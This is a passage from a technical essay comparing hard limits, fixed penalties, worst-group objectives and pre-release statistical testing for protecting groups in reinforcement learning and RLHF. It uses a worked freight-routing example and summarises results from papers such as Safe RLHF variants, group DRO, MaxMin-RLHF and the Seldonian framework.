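An absolute limit on expected harm violates independence and continuity. Suppose the city in the freight example ranks policies by reward, but ranks every policy that meets the limits of 2 above every policy that breaks one. It prefers using the ring road every night, which earns 4, to using route A every night, which earns 10 but causes a harm of 8 to group 2. Now suppose each option is followed with probability 1/4, and the ring road is used otherwise. The first option is still the ring road every night. The second now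 earns an expected 5.5 and causes an expected harm of exactly 2, which meets the limit, so the city prefers it. Mixing both options with the same chance of the ring road has reversed the city's preference, which independence forbids.

Continuity fails because the best permitted policy, which earns 6.5, has no room to spare. Mix in even a tiny chance of using route A every night and group 2's expected harm exceeds 2, so the mixture ranks below the ring road. Without the added chance it ranks above. No mixture is exactly as good as the ring road. (Bowling and colleagues make both points with a two-step environment. In their continuity example, the option they call infeasible actually meets the constraint according to their own table, but the claim is correct.)

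An advocate of prices can use this as an objection to limits. Under a limit, whether a lorry may use route A tonight depends on what would have happened if the draw had gone differently. For the same reason, the best policy under a limit changes with the mix of starting states, whereas under a price the merit of an action depends only on what follows from it. A defender of limits can reply that a resident guaranteed at most 2 units of harm cares about the policy as a whole, so it is reasonable to judge it as a whole. Bowling and colleagues don't settle this. They show what the hypothesis requires, and they note that independence met with scepticism when it was new. They also give an efficient algorithm that turns any ranking that meets the five conditions into a reward, but the designer still has to supply the ranking, and so has to decide how much lost sleep to accept for a delivery.

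### The practical advantages of a price

With a penalty on harm, the system receives $r - \sum_g w_g h_g$ at each step, where $w_g$ is the penalty weight for group $g$. Any standard training code can maximise this. The problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The city can use that policy and doesn't have to explain to residents why a random draw decided how their night went.

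Fixed weights also avoid the instability of multipliers, which never settled in the freight example. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for language models. It argues that the guarantees for multiplier training hold only on average over the policies seen during training, and that the parameters of a large model cannot be averaged.

A price on harm also still works as an objective when no policy meets all the limits. In that case the constrained problem has no solution and the multipliers keep rising. A penalised objective still ranks every policy, so training settles on a compromise, though it may not be one anybody would have chosen.

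Finally, a limit gives no weight to harm below it. With a limit of 2, a policy that does a harm of 1.9 beats a harmless one if it delivers one more parcel. A policy that does a harm of 2.1 is ruled out however much freight it delivers, even though 1.9 and 2.1 units of lost sleep are nearly the same injury. A price makes every unit of harm count equally. Designers can combine the two by subtracting priced harm from the reward and keeping the limits as a backstop. This answers the objection about harm below the limit, but not the other objections to limits.

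### Three kinds of penalty

"Adding a penalty" can mean at least three different objectives. As before, $J_g$ is the expected harm to group $g$, $H_g$ is the harm in one episode, and $d_g$ is the limit.

| Penalty | Objective | When the system pays |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $J_R - \sum_g w_g J_g$ | for all harm |
| Average-based | $J_R - \sum_g w_g \max(0,\, J_g - d_g)$ | when average harm exceeds the limit |
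| Episode-based | $J_R - \sum_g w_g\, \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, H_g - d_g)]$ | in every episode that exceeds the limit |

The plain penalty contains no limit. It is the adjusted reward from multiplier training with the multipliers held fixed, and it satisfies all five of Bowling and colleagues' conditions. Whether some choice of weights can give it the same effect as a limit is a separate dispute. The other two penalties include the limit in the objective.

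For the average-based penalty there is a classical result, the exact-penalty theorem, which states that a large enough finite weight recovers the constrained solution. The proof is short when the duality gap is zero. At the best multipliers $\lambda^\star_g$, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds $P^\star$, the best reward that the limits permit. For every policy, therefore,

$$J_R \;\le\; P^\star + \sum_g \lambda^\star_g (J_g - d_g) \;\le\; P^\star + \sum_g \lambda^\star_g \max(0,\, J_g - d_g).$$

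Subtracting the penalty from both ends gives

$$J_R - \sum_g w_g \max(0,\, J_g - d_g) \;\le\; P^\star - \sum_g (w_g - \lambda^\star_g)\max(0,\, J_g - d_g).$$

If every weight is larger than the corresponding multiplier, any policy that breaks a limit scores less than $P^\star$. The best permitted policy incurs no penalty and scores exactly $P^\star$, so it is optimal. The kink at the limit is essential because a squared penalty, which has no kink, is almost zero for a tiny violation. With a squared penalty, wherever tightening a limit would reduce the reward, the best policy goes slightly over that limit.

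The designer can choose a large enough weight without first finding the multipliers. The Slater condition bounds their sum by $(P^\star - R_0)/m$, where $R_0$ is the reward of a known policy and $m$ is the room it leaves under every limit. Since $P^\star$ can't exceed $R_{\text{free}}$, the best reward without limits, any weight above $(R_{\text{free}} - R_0)/m$ is enough. For the freight limits this threshold is 3, while the largest multiplier is only 3/4. In theory, choosing a larger weight than necessary does no damage, because all sufficiently large weights have the same optimum. This is an advantage over the plain penalty, where a weight that is too large reduces the reward.

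The average-based penalty gives up some of the simplicity that made prices attractive. It depends on an average over runs, so it is not a sum of rewards for single steps, and the training code has to estimate $J_g$ from recent episodes. The multiplier on harm effectively jumps from 0 to $w_g$ when that estimate rises above the limit. With a large weight, this objective produces the same reversal as the absolute limit in the freight example, so it violates independence too.

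### Charging for harm as it builds up

The episode-based penalty can be an ordinary reward if the state includes a running total of the harm in each episode. When the total first passes the limit, the system receives a penalty for the excess, and later a penalty for each further unit of harm. Bowling and colleagues also suggest enlarging the state for a goal that penalises variance.

This is stricter than the average-based penalty, which lets good episodes offset bad ones. Here a policy is penalized for its bad episodes even if its average harm is below the limit. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, also see an advantage for learning, because a running total shows the step at which the harm exceeded the limit, while a penalty on the average doesn't show which episodes caused the problem.

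They first analyse a harsher version that charges for the whole accumulated harm, not just the excess, in any episode over the limit. For a single limit $d$, let $R_{\text{safe}}$ be the best reward when every episode must stay within it. They prove that the best policy for the penalised objective has an expected harm of at most $d$ if

$$w \;\ge\; \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\varphi}, \qquad \varphi = d - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[H \cdot \mathbf{1}\{H \le d\}\big].$$

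The expectation in $\varphi$ counts only the harm from episodes within the limit. The proof compares the winning policy with one that never exceeds the limit and therefore earns $R_{\text{safe}}$ without penalty. The winning policy must score at least as much, and its reward is at most $R_{\text{free}}$, so its expected penalty is at most $R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}}$. The expected harm from its episodes over the limit is then at most $(R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}})/w$, which is at most $\varphi$. Its other episodes contribute at most $d - \varphi$, so its total expected harm is at most $d$.

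The theorem ensures that the policy is feasible, but not that it earns the best reward the limit permits. Its condition can also be impossible to meet with any finite weight. For example, the four-night freight rota does a harm of exactly 8 to each group in every episode, which uses up the whole allowance, so $\varphi$ is zero. A related threshold, $(R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}})/(\alpha d)$, avoids this problem and keeps the probability of exceeding the limit to at most $\alpha$.

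Jiang and colleagues prove that when only the excess is penalized, any positive weight $w$ gives the best policy for some limit $\beta$ on the expected excess $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, H - d)]$. The designer doesn't choose $\beta$ directly, but it is at most $(R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}})/w$, so it shrinks to zero as the weight grows. Raising the weight therefore moves the system towards keeping harm within $d$ in every episode, rather than only on average. This suits a designer who wants the stricter limit, but wastes reward if the limit on average harm is enough.

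The results extend to several limits, with a separate weight and running total for each, so twenty groups would add twenty numbers to the state. Even with one added number, Jiang and colleagues' version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed on a task in which a car had to merge into traffic. They blame the size of the enlarged state space.

The results were better on a grid where the short path to the goal crosses pits and the expected cost must stay at or below 2. Two algorithms with running totals, Safe DQN and Safe SAC, met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. Two earlier methods for constrained problems failed to meet it, including one that earned more reward but exceeded the limit by more than a factor of two. Safe SAC worked with penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10, which suggests that the weight may not need precise tuning. A weight of 0.001 was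 close to having no penalty.

These experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect, though. Safe SAC also uses an estimate of future cost to rule out actions, and in the main runs both algorithms lowered the penalty's weight whenever recent episodes had stayed within the limit. Jiang and colleagues concede that the starting weight and its lower bound may need tuning for each environment.

### A fixed penalty for language models

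Pandit and colleagues apply the average-based penalty to chatbots. Their system, Certifiable Safe RLHF, keeps most of the Safe RLHF training procedure but replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty on average cost above the limit. It also uses a new cost model, trained on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe rather than on comparisons between pairs of answers. They argue that comparisons can lead a cost model to score a harmless answer as unsafe merely because another answer is even safer.

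To separate the two changes, they trained a model with each combination and had people judge the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. This is the most direct evidence here for a fixed penalty over a multiplier, but it is not strong, because Pandit and colleagues don't report how many prompts the percentages cover, and they drew the prompts from the collection they built for their own cost model.

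In a larger test, people compared answers to 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new system won 59 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54 per cent on helpfulness. Against two versions of SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps, it won only 52 and 51 per cent on harmlessness, though it did better on helpfulness.

"Certifiable" refers to a guarantee that average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if the weight $w$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ scores below $R_{\max} - w\varepsilon$, which is at most zero, while a feasible policy scores at least zero if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the weight has to be twice as large.

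This is weaker than the exact-penalty theorem because it allows a small violation, but it doesn't need a zero duality gap, so it applies to whatever policies a network can represent, as long as one of them is feasible. It also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it covers only the average cost over all prompts, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

In practice they still had to search for a weight, and they chose a moderate one after trying several. With a weight of 30, every answer in the test moved into the safe range, but many became much less helpful. When they let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round safety training, remained unsafe. According to the exact-penalty theorem, this search should be unnecessary, because a weight that is larger than needed does not reduce helpfulness. The loss of helpfulness probably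 comes from the training process, where a noisy estimate of average cost can trigger the full penalty even when the true average is within the limit.

### A fixed penalty on gaps between groups

Designers can put a price on almost anything they can measure, including unequal treatment. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a fairness penalty to PPO and call the result Fair-PPO. Its main form penalises the gap between two groups:

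$$\alpha\,\big|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0\big| + \beta\,\big|\bar V_1 - \bar V_0\big|,$$

where $\bar G$ is a group's average past return and $\bar V$ the average return that the system predicts for it. The method prices a difference between groups and not the harm to either, so the penalty can fall because the better-off group loses.

One of their two tests is a simulated hospital, in which three learning agents direct patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. The two groups are patients with impaired mobility and everyone else. La Malfa and colleagues compared Fair-PPO with plain PPO and two existing fairness methods, FEN and SOTO. FEN switches between an efficient policy and several fairer ones, and SOTO combines a self-interested policy with one that serves the whole team.

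| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The best Fair-PPO policy reduced the gap by 22 per cent compared with PPO but treated 35 per cent fewer patients, who waited slightly longer for an escort. With another set of weights, the gap was wider than with no penalty. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, with a wider gap, and many hospitals would surely prefer that result. In a second comparison, which measured gaps within priority levels, PPO treated only 64 patients a day. PPO has no fairness penalty in either comparison, so variation between runs may explain much of the apparent effect of the weights.

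Fair-PPO did better in the other test, a game in which agents grow and eat berries and some can move only every second turn. Several weight settings produced smaller gaps than PPO, usually with some loss of reward, and the trade-off was about as good as SOTO's. Under the fairest policies, agents spent more time ripening bushes, which helps other agents, and less time eating. FEN had the smallest gap but much lower rewards.

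La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but state no bound on the gap that a given combination will leave. The first term of the penalty formula uses past returns, which are fixed by the time the system updates its policy, so, taken literally, the term has no gradient and cannot change the policy. The second term acts on predicted returns, and a system can bring its predictions for two groups closer together without treating the groups more equally.

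## The case for protecting the worst-off group

Limits and penalty weights are both numbers that somebody has to choose for every group. A worst-group objective does without them. It judges a policy by the outcome of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_g\; U_g(\pi),$$

where $U_g(\pi)$ is the expected outcome for group $g$, with higher values better. If only harm counts, $U_g = -J_g$, and the problem is to find the policy whose largest group harm is as small as possible, $\min_\pi \max_g J_g(\pi)$.

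Protecting the worst-off group does not require a council to decide how much lost sleep is tolerable. The problem also always has a solution, whereas a set of per-group limits may be impossible to meet. A group's size makes no difference, so an average cannot hide harm to a small group.

In the freight example, this objective always selects the ring road, C, which harms nobody and gives a reward of 4. Harm limits of 2 would allow a reward of 6.5, so the city gives up 2.5 units of reward to remove harm it might have been willing to accept. The objective does not include freight, so no increase in freight can justify any lost sleep.

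For freight to count, the designer has to include it in each group's outcome. Suppose both groups benefit equally from deliveries, and one unit of freight makes up for one unit of lost sleep, so that $U_g = J_R - J_g$. Route A then gives the two groups outcomes of (10, 2), B gives (0, 8) and C gives (4, 4). The best policy uses A and B with probability 1/2 each, which gives both groups 5. It earns a reward of 9, but each group's expected harm is 4, twice the earlier limit. The designer no longer has to set a limit but does have to set an exchange rate between freight and harm, as with a price on harm. The best policy can change abruptly with that rate. It stays the same for any rate between 0.25 and 1.25 units of freight per unit of harm, but at any higher rate the ring road is best again.

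### A game between the policy and an adversary

The usual way to solve a worst-group problem is to treat it as a game. An adversary holds a weight $q_g$ for each group. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1. A weighted average is never below its smallest member, and the adversary can reach that member by putting all the weight on it, so

$$\min_g U_g(\pi) = \min_q \sum_g q_g\, U_g(\pi).$$

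Training then alternates between the two players:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Find the policy that maximises the weighted sum of outcomes, as in the policy step of multiplier training.
3. Estimate each group's outcome under that policy.
4. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(-\eta\, U_g)$, divide all the weights by their total, and return to step 2.

The update in step 4 is called multiplicative weights. It moves weight towards groups that do badly, at a speed that depends on $\eta$. For the freight outcomes above, $\eta = (\ln 2)/8$ is convenient because an 8-unit lead then halves a group's weight relative to the other's.

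| Round | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Weighted outcome of A, B, C | Route chosen | Outcomes for groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6, 4, 4 | A | (10, 2) |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4.67, 5.33, 4 | B | (0, 8) |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6, 4, 4 | A | (10, 2) |

The rounds keep alternating, so each route's share averages 1/2, which is the best policy. The weights move back and forth across (3/8, 5/8), where A and B have the same weighted outcome of 5.

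This works in general, for averages over rounds. Let $V$ be the best worst-group outcome that any policy can achieve. In every round the policy is the best reply to the current weights, so its weighted outcome is at least $V$. A standard bound on multiplicative weights shows that, over many rounds, the adversary does nearly as well as if it had picked the single worst-off group from the start. Together these facts imply that a policy which draws one of the $T$ rounds at random, and follows the rule from that round, falls short of $V$ by at most

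$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln G}{2T}}$$

for a suitable $\eta$, where $B$ is the range of possible outcomes and $G$ the number of groups. Because of the logarithm, going from two groups to twenty requires only about 4.3 times as many rounds for the same guarantee, although very many overlapping groups create difficulties of their own.

### Who sets the limit

For harm, the worst-group problem is the same as

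$$\min_{\pi,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_g(\pi) \le t \;\text{ for every group } g.$$

These are per-group limits at a common level $t$. In a CMDP the designer sets that level, and here the optimiser pushes it as low as any policy can go (which makes the result useful for finding the tightest feasible limit). The Lagrangian makes the relation exact:

$$t + \sum_g \lambda_g\big(J_g(\pi) - t\big) = \Big(1 - \sum_g \lambda_g\Big)t + \sum_g \lambda_g J_g(\pi).$$

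If the multipliers did not sum to 1, moving $t$ far enough up or down would make this expression arbitrarily low. The multipliers therefore sum to 1 at the solution, and they are the adversary's weights.

In a CMDP the multipliers can have any total. For the freight limits of 2 they are 1/2 and 3/4, and each measures how much reward is lost per unit of tightening its limit. Worst-group weights on harm measure only how the pressure to reduce harm is divided among groups. If every group's harm is below its limit, all the multipliers shrink to zero. A worst-group weight, however, rises whenever its group's harm exceeds roughly the weighted average across groups. Since the weights always sum to 1, the pressure to reduce harm continues no matter how small the harm becomes.

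### Worst-group training of classifiers

Much of the practical experience with worst-group objectives comes from classification. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to do well under the worst of a set of possible data distributions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group DRO, where the set contains every mixture of some predefined groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst-off group. Research on minimax group fairness, including a 2021 paper by Diana and colleagues, applies the same objective to social groups.

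Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets in which a clue gives the right answer for most examples but misleads on the rest. In Waterbirds, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify a celebrity's hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" often signal a contradiction but do not prove one. The table gives accuracy on new data, in per cent. "Early stopping" means ending training before the model fits every training example.

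| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO with early stopping | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 97.3 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 81.4 |

Group DRO alone made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. A large network can classify nearly every training example correctly, so the worst group's training loss gets close to zero and there is little left to reduce. Early stopping ends training while the network still makes some errors, but it does not help by itself. With ordinary training, it reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7 per cent.

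The worst-group objective gives a small group full weight but doesn't make up for its lack of data, so models still generalise worse on small groups. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $C$ is a constant to tune.

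### Preference averaging and MaxMin-RLHF

Training a chatbot on human feedback normally uses one reward model for everybody. If 80 per cent of the comparisons come from people who choose long answers nine times out of ten, and the rest come from people who choose them one time in ten, the pooled data show a 74 per cent preference for long answers. Training the chatbot to maximise that reward favours giving everyone long answers.

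In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that, under this preference averaging, the policy trained on a single reward falls short of a group's own best policy by at least an amount proportional to $\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)$, where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. They call this an impossibility result, though it is a lower bound on the shortfall. The group's share has a limited effect on the bound, which only about doubles when the group shrinks from half the population to 1 per cent.

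Their remedy is to learn a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group and solve

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the answer, and the last term penalises drift from the original model. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, an expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between sorting people into groups and refitting the reward models. Training then updates the policy on the reward of the group that currently scores lowest, as if the adversary moved all its weight at once. *MPO* (2025) contrasts this with weighted multi-objective RLHF, where the designer fixes weights that sum to 1 in advance, and sees practical limitations in both.

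Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure how much damage averaging preferences does. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons between answers. A third of the raters preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third formal, technical ones. A single reward model correctly predicted 46.9 per cent of the choices in the test data. When they sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a reward model for each, accuracy rose to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

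This is weak evidence about averaging. The single model got less than half the choices right, which is worse than chance, so something beyond averaging probably went wrong. Gopinadh and colleagues also attribute the gap to a majority dominating minorities, but the three groups they created were equal in size. They didn't train a chatbot or use a worst-group objective, so their experiment is relevant only to whether to keep separate reward models.

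### When the worst-off group is also small

A separate reward model for each group can learn only from that group's data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows that the error bound for a group's reward model in MaxMin-RLHF shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a minority supplies 1 per cent of the data, its error bound is about ten times as wide as it would be with the whole dataset. Identifying the worst-off group also takes data, and the number of comparisons that the paper proves sufficient grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly the worst-off group stands apart from the next.

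SharedRep-RLHF keeps the worst-group objective but learns the groups' reward models together. One layer of the network is trained on every group's comparisons and represents traits that people may value, such as brevity. Each group has its own weights on those traits, so a small group needs to supply only enough data to set its weights.

The experiments compare the methods on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics and single-turn dialogue. The main results cover the first two, with simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wants short text, while the minority weights positive sentiment at 70 per cent and brevity at 30 per cent. In the mathematics task, both groups weight correctness at 20 per cent. The majority gives the remaining 80 per cent to brevity, and the minority gives it to step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score.

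| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. On reviews, MaxMin-RLHF's results for the minority got steadily worse as the minority's share fell, and SharedRep-RLHF did better at every share. The reviews task suits SharedRep-RLHF because both groups were set up to value brevity. On mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF did better at shares up to 10 per cent and worse at 15 and 20 per cent. MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher with a 1 per cent minority than with 5 or 10 per cent, which the theory does not predict, so differences between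 training runs may account for part of these results.

The weakness comes from the estimated outcomes, not the worst-group objective. Per-group limits would have the same weakness if the designer had to learn each group's harm signal from a few complaints.

### Softer weights

Each MaxMin-RLHF update uses only the group that is currently worst off. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) lets all groups contribute to each update, with more weight on those that have scored badly recently. A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. If the scores are almost equal, APPA takes a plain average.

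The experiments used survey questions, with countries as the groups in one dataset (GlobalQA) and American demographic groups in the other (OQA). Each group kept its data private and reported only scores. In the harder of two tasks, a model had to rank the answer options as the groups would. The table shows the average score across groups, then the worst group's score.

| Dataset and model | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
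|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| GlobalQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| GlobalQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |
| OQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| OQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |
| OQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.450, 0.230 |

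Using the minimum gave the worst group a higher score than averaging did in all six rows, but lowered the average score in three. APPA scored higher than the minimum for the worst group in four rows and slightly lower in two. The headline 28 per cent gain over averaging comes from the first row (0.461 against 0.359). For Gemma on OQA, the worst group scored 0.318 before any reinforcement learning, which is higher than its score under any of the three rules. The scores measure agreement with a model that predicts each group's answers, not with people.

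It is odd that APPA does better for the worst-off group than the minimum rule, which is designed to help that group. One likely reason is that Srewa and colleagues combine the groups' scores separately for each answer. The minimum rule then maximises the average of the worst scores, $\mathbb{E}[\min_g U_g]$, instead of the worst of the average scores, $\min_g \mathbb{E}[U_g]$. In the freight example, with freight counted in the outcomes, splitting the nights between A and B gives each group 5 on average, but the worse-off group gets 2 on nights with A and 0 on nights with B, an average of 1. Applying the minimum rule each night would therefore favour the ring road, which gives everyone 4, less than the 5 each group would average by splitting the nights. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off group every night may prefer that, but MaxMin-RLHF has a different objective.

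### Adding a limit to the worst-group objective

A designer can stop a worst-group objective from sacrificing everything else by setting a minimum reward. If the city minimises the largest group harm while earning a reward of at least 6.5, each group's harm is 2, and the policy is the same as under per-group harm limits of 2. The designer still has to choose a number, but it is the lowest acceptable reward instead of the highest acceptable harm.

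Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, used this combination without training any model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the user's question. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, generate 55 system prompts for medical questions and another 55 for financial ones, and reviewed the prompts by hand. Each question came in 24 phrasings, which varied the language and how much the user seemed to know, among other things. Another language model graded the answers on three measures, with lower scores for better answers, which gave 72 combinations of phrasing and measure. They then used a linear programme to choose how often to use each prompt, minimising the highest average loss on any combination. The overall mean could be at most 0.5 per cent worse than with the prompt that was best on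 average.

Every solution mixed two to six prompts. As with the freight routes, a mixture can protect groups that no single choice serves well together. Across five chatbots and both fields, the method lowered the worst of the 72 scores on new questions by an average of 13.7 per cent, compared with using no system prompt from the pool. Most of this reduction came from having a good prompt at all. Averaged over the ten tests, the worst score was 2.50 without a prompt, 2.20 with the prompt that was best on average, and 2.17 with the constrained mixture. The mixture beat the best-on-average prompt on the worst score in eight of the ten tests, and on the mean over the worst quarter of combinations in all ten. These gains are small, but the overall mean hardly changed.

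### When nothing can help the worst-off group

Suppose a third group lives beside the city's freight depot and loses 5 units of sleep a night whichever route the lorries take. The largest group harm is then at least 5 under every policy, so the worst-group objective for harm ranks all policies that keep the other two groups' harms at or below 5 equally. The ring road, with harms of (0, 0, 5), ranks no higher than a policy with harms of (3, 5, 5). During training, the adversary moves nearly all its weight to the depot group, whose harm no policy can change, and the other groups lose their protection.

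Counting freight makes this worse. If one unit of freight is worth one unit of sleep, the best policy without the depot group splits the nights equally between A and B, for harms of (4, 4). With the depot group included, the best policy uses A on five eighths of nights and B on the rest, which raises the reward from 9 to 9.25. Group 2's harm rises from 4 to 5 only because the depot group is already that badly off.

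One reply is to measure regret, the difference between a group's harm and the lowest harm that any policy could achieve for it:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_g\; \Big(J_g(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} J_g(\pi')\Big).$$

The depot group's regret is always zero, so it has no effect on which policy is best, and the ring road is again the best policy. Regret also solves a problem with learned reward models. Comparisons between answers show only differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward in one group's model would fit the data equally well but would change which group appears worst off. Regret stays the same because the added constant cancels. Chakraborty and colleagues define each group's shortfall as a regret in their theorem, but their training objective compares the rewards themselves.

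Regret has its own drawbacks. The designer has to train a separate policy for each group to find that group's best possible outcome. Regret also ignores the harm the depot residents already endure. A new route that raised their harm from 5 to 6 would count the same as one that raised group 1's harm from 0 to 1.

Another reply is to keep separate limits and add a worst-group term to the reward. The limits of 2 for groups 1 and 2 then apply regardless of the harm at the depot, and the best permitted policy again earns 6.5. The worst-group term has no effect while the depot's harm is fixed, but if the city bought quieter lorries for some of its runs, the term would reward using them at the depot.

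## The case for testing every limit before release

A policy can meet every limit in training and still break one in use. Training estimates harm from a finite set of records and searches for policies that look good on those records. A policy that harms 6 per cent of a group would meet a 5 per cent limit in about a third of samples of 200 people from that group. An optimiser that compares many such policies on one sample is likely to pick one that meets the limit by chance. Advocates of testing hold that a limit protects people only once the designer has checked the finished policy on data that training did not use. They add that a method must be able to end without releasing a policy.

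### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this view into a definition. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, if it rarely returns a solution that breaks the user's limits. For per-group harm limits the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(J_g(\mathrm{alg}(D)) \le d_g\big) \ge 1-\delta_g \;\text{ for every group } g,$$

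where $D$ is the data, $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and $\delta_g$ is the error probability that the user accepts for group $g$. The probability refers to the luck of the draw in collecting data. It does not limit how often a bad night occurs, because $J_g$ is still an average.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate policy on the first part, aiming for one that is likely to pass the test.
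3. On the second part, compute an upper confidence bound on each group's harm. With $\delta_g = 0.05$, the bound falls below the true harm in at most 5 per cent of samples.
4. Release the candidate if every bound is at or below its limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The candidate policy is fixed before anyone looks at the second part of the data, so standard statistical bounds apply however the designer trained it, whether with multipliers, a penalty weight or a worst-group objective. Testing therefore mainly replaces the habit of releasing the trained policy unchecked, rather than the training methods themselves.

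UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website that explains the framework, says an algorithm should be allowed to return "no solution found" because the user may ask for something impossible, such as meeting several conflicting definitions of fairness, or may demand high confidence while supplying little data. The site adds that the guarantee is less than certain because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

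Thomas and colleagues first tested the framework by predicting the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference within the chosen limit of 0.05 points and always found a solution. This limit applied to the gap between groups, but the procedure is the same for a limit on harm.

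### How many people a test needs

Suppose a policy may harm at most 5 per cent of each group, where harm is a yes-or-no event such as a wrongly refused loan, and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded outcome, gives the upper bound

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the recorded rate and $n$ the number of people tested. With $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 20/2n}$, which is 1.2 percentage points for a group of 10,000 and 8.7 points for a group of 200. The small group fails the test even if the policy harmed none of its members in the sample. A group with no recorded harm needs at least 600 people to pass.

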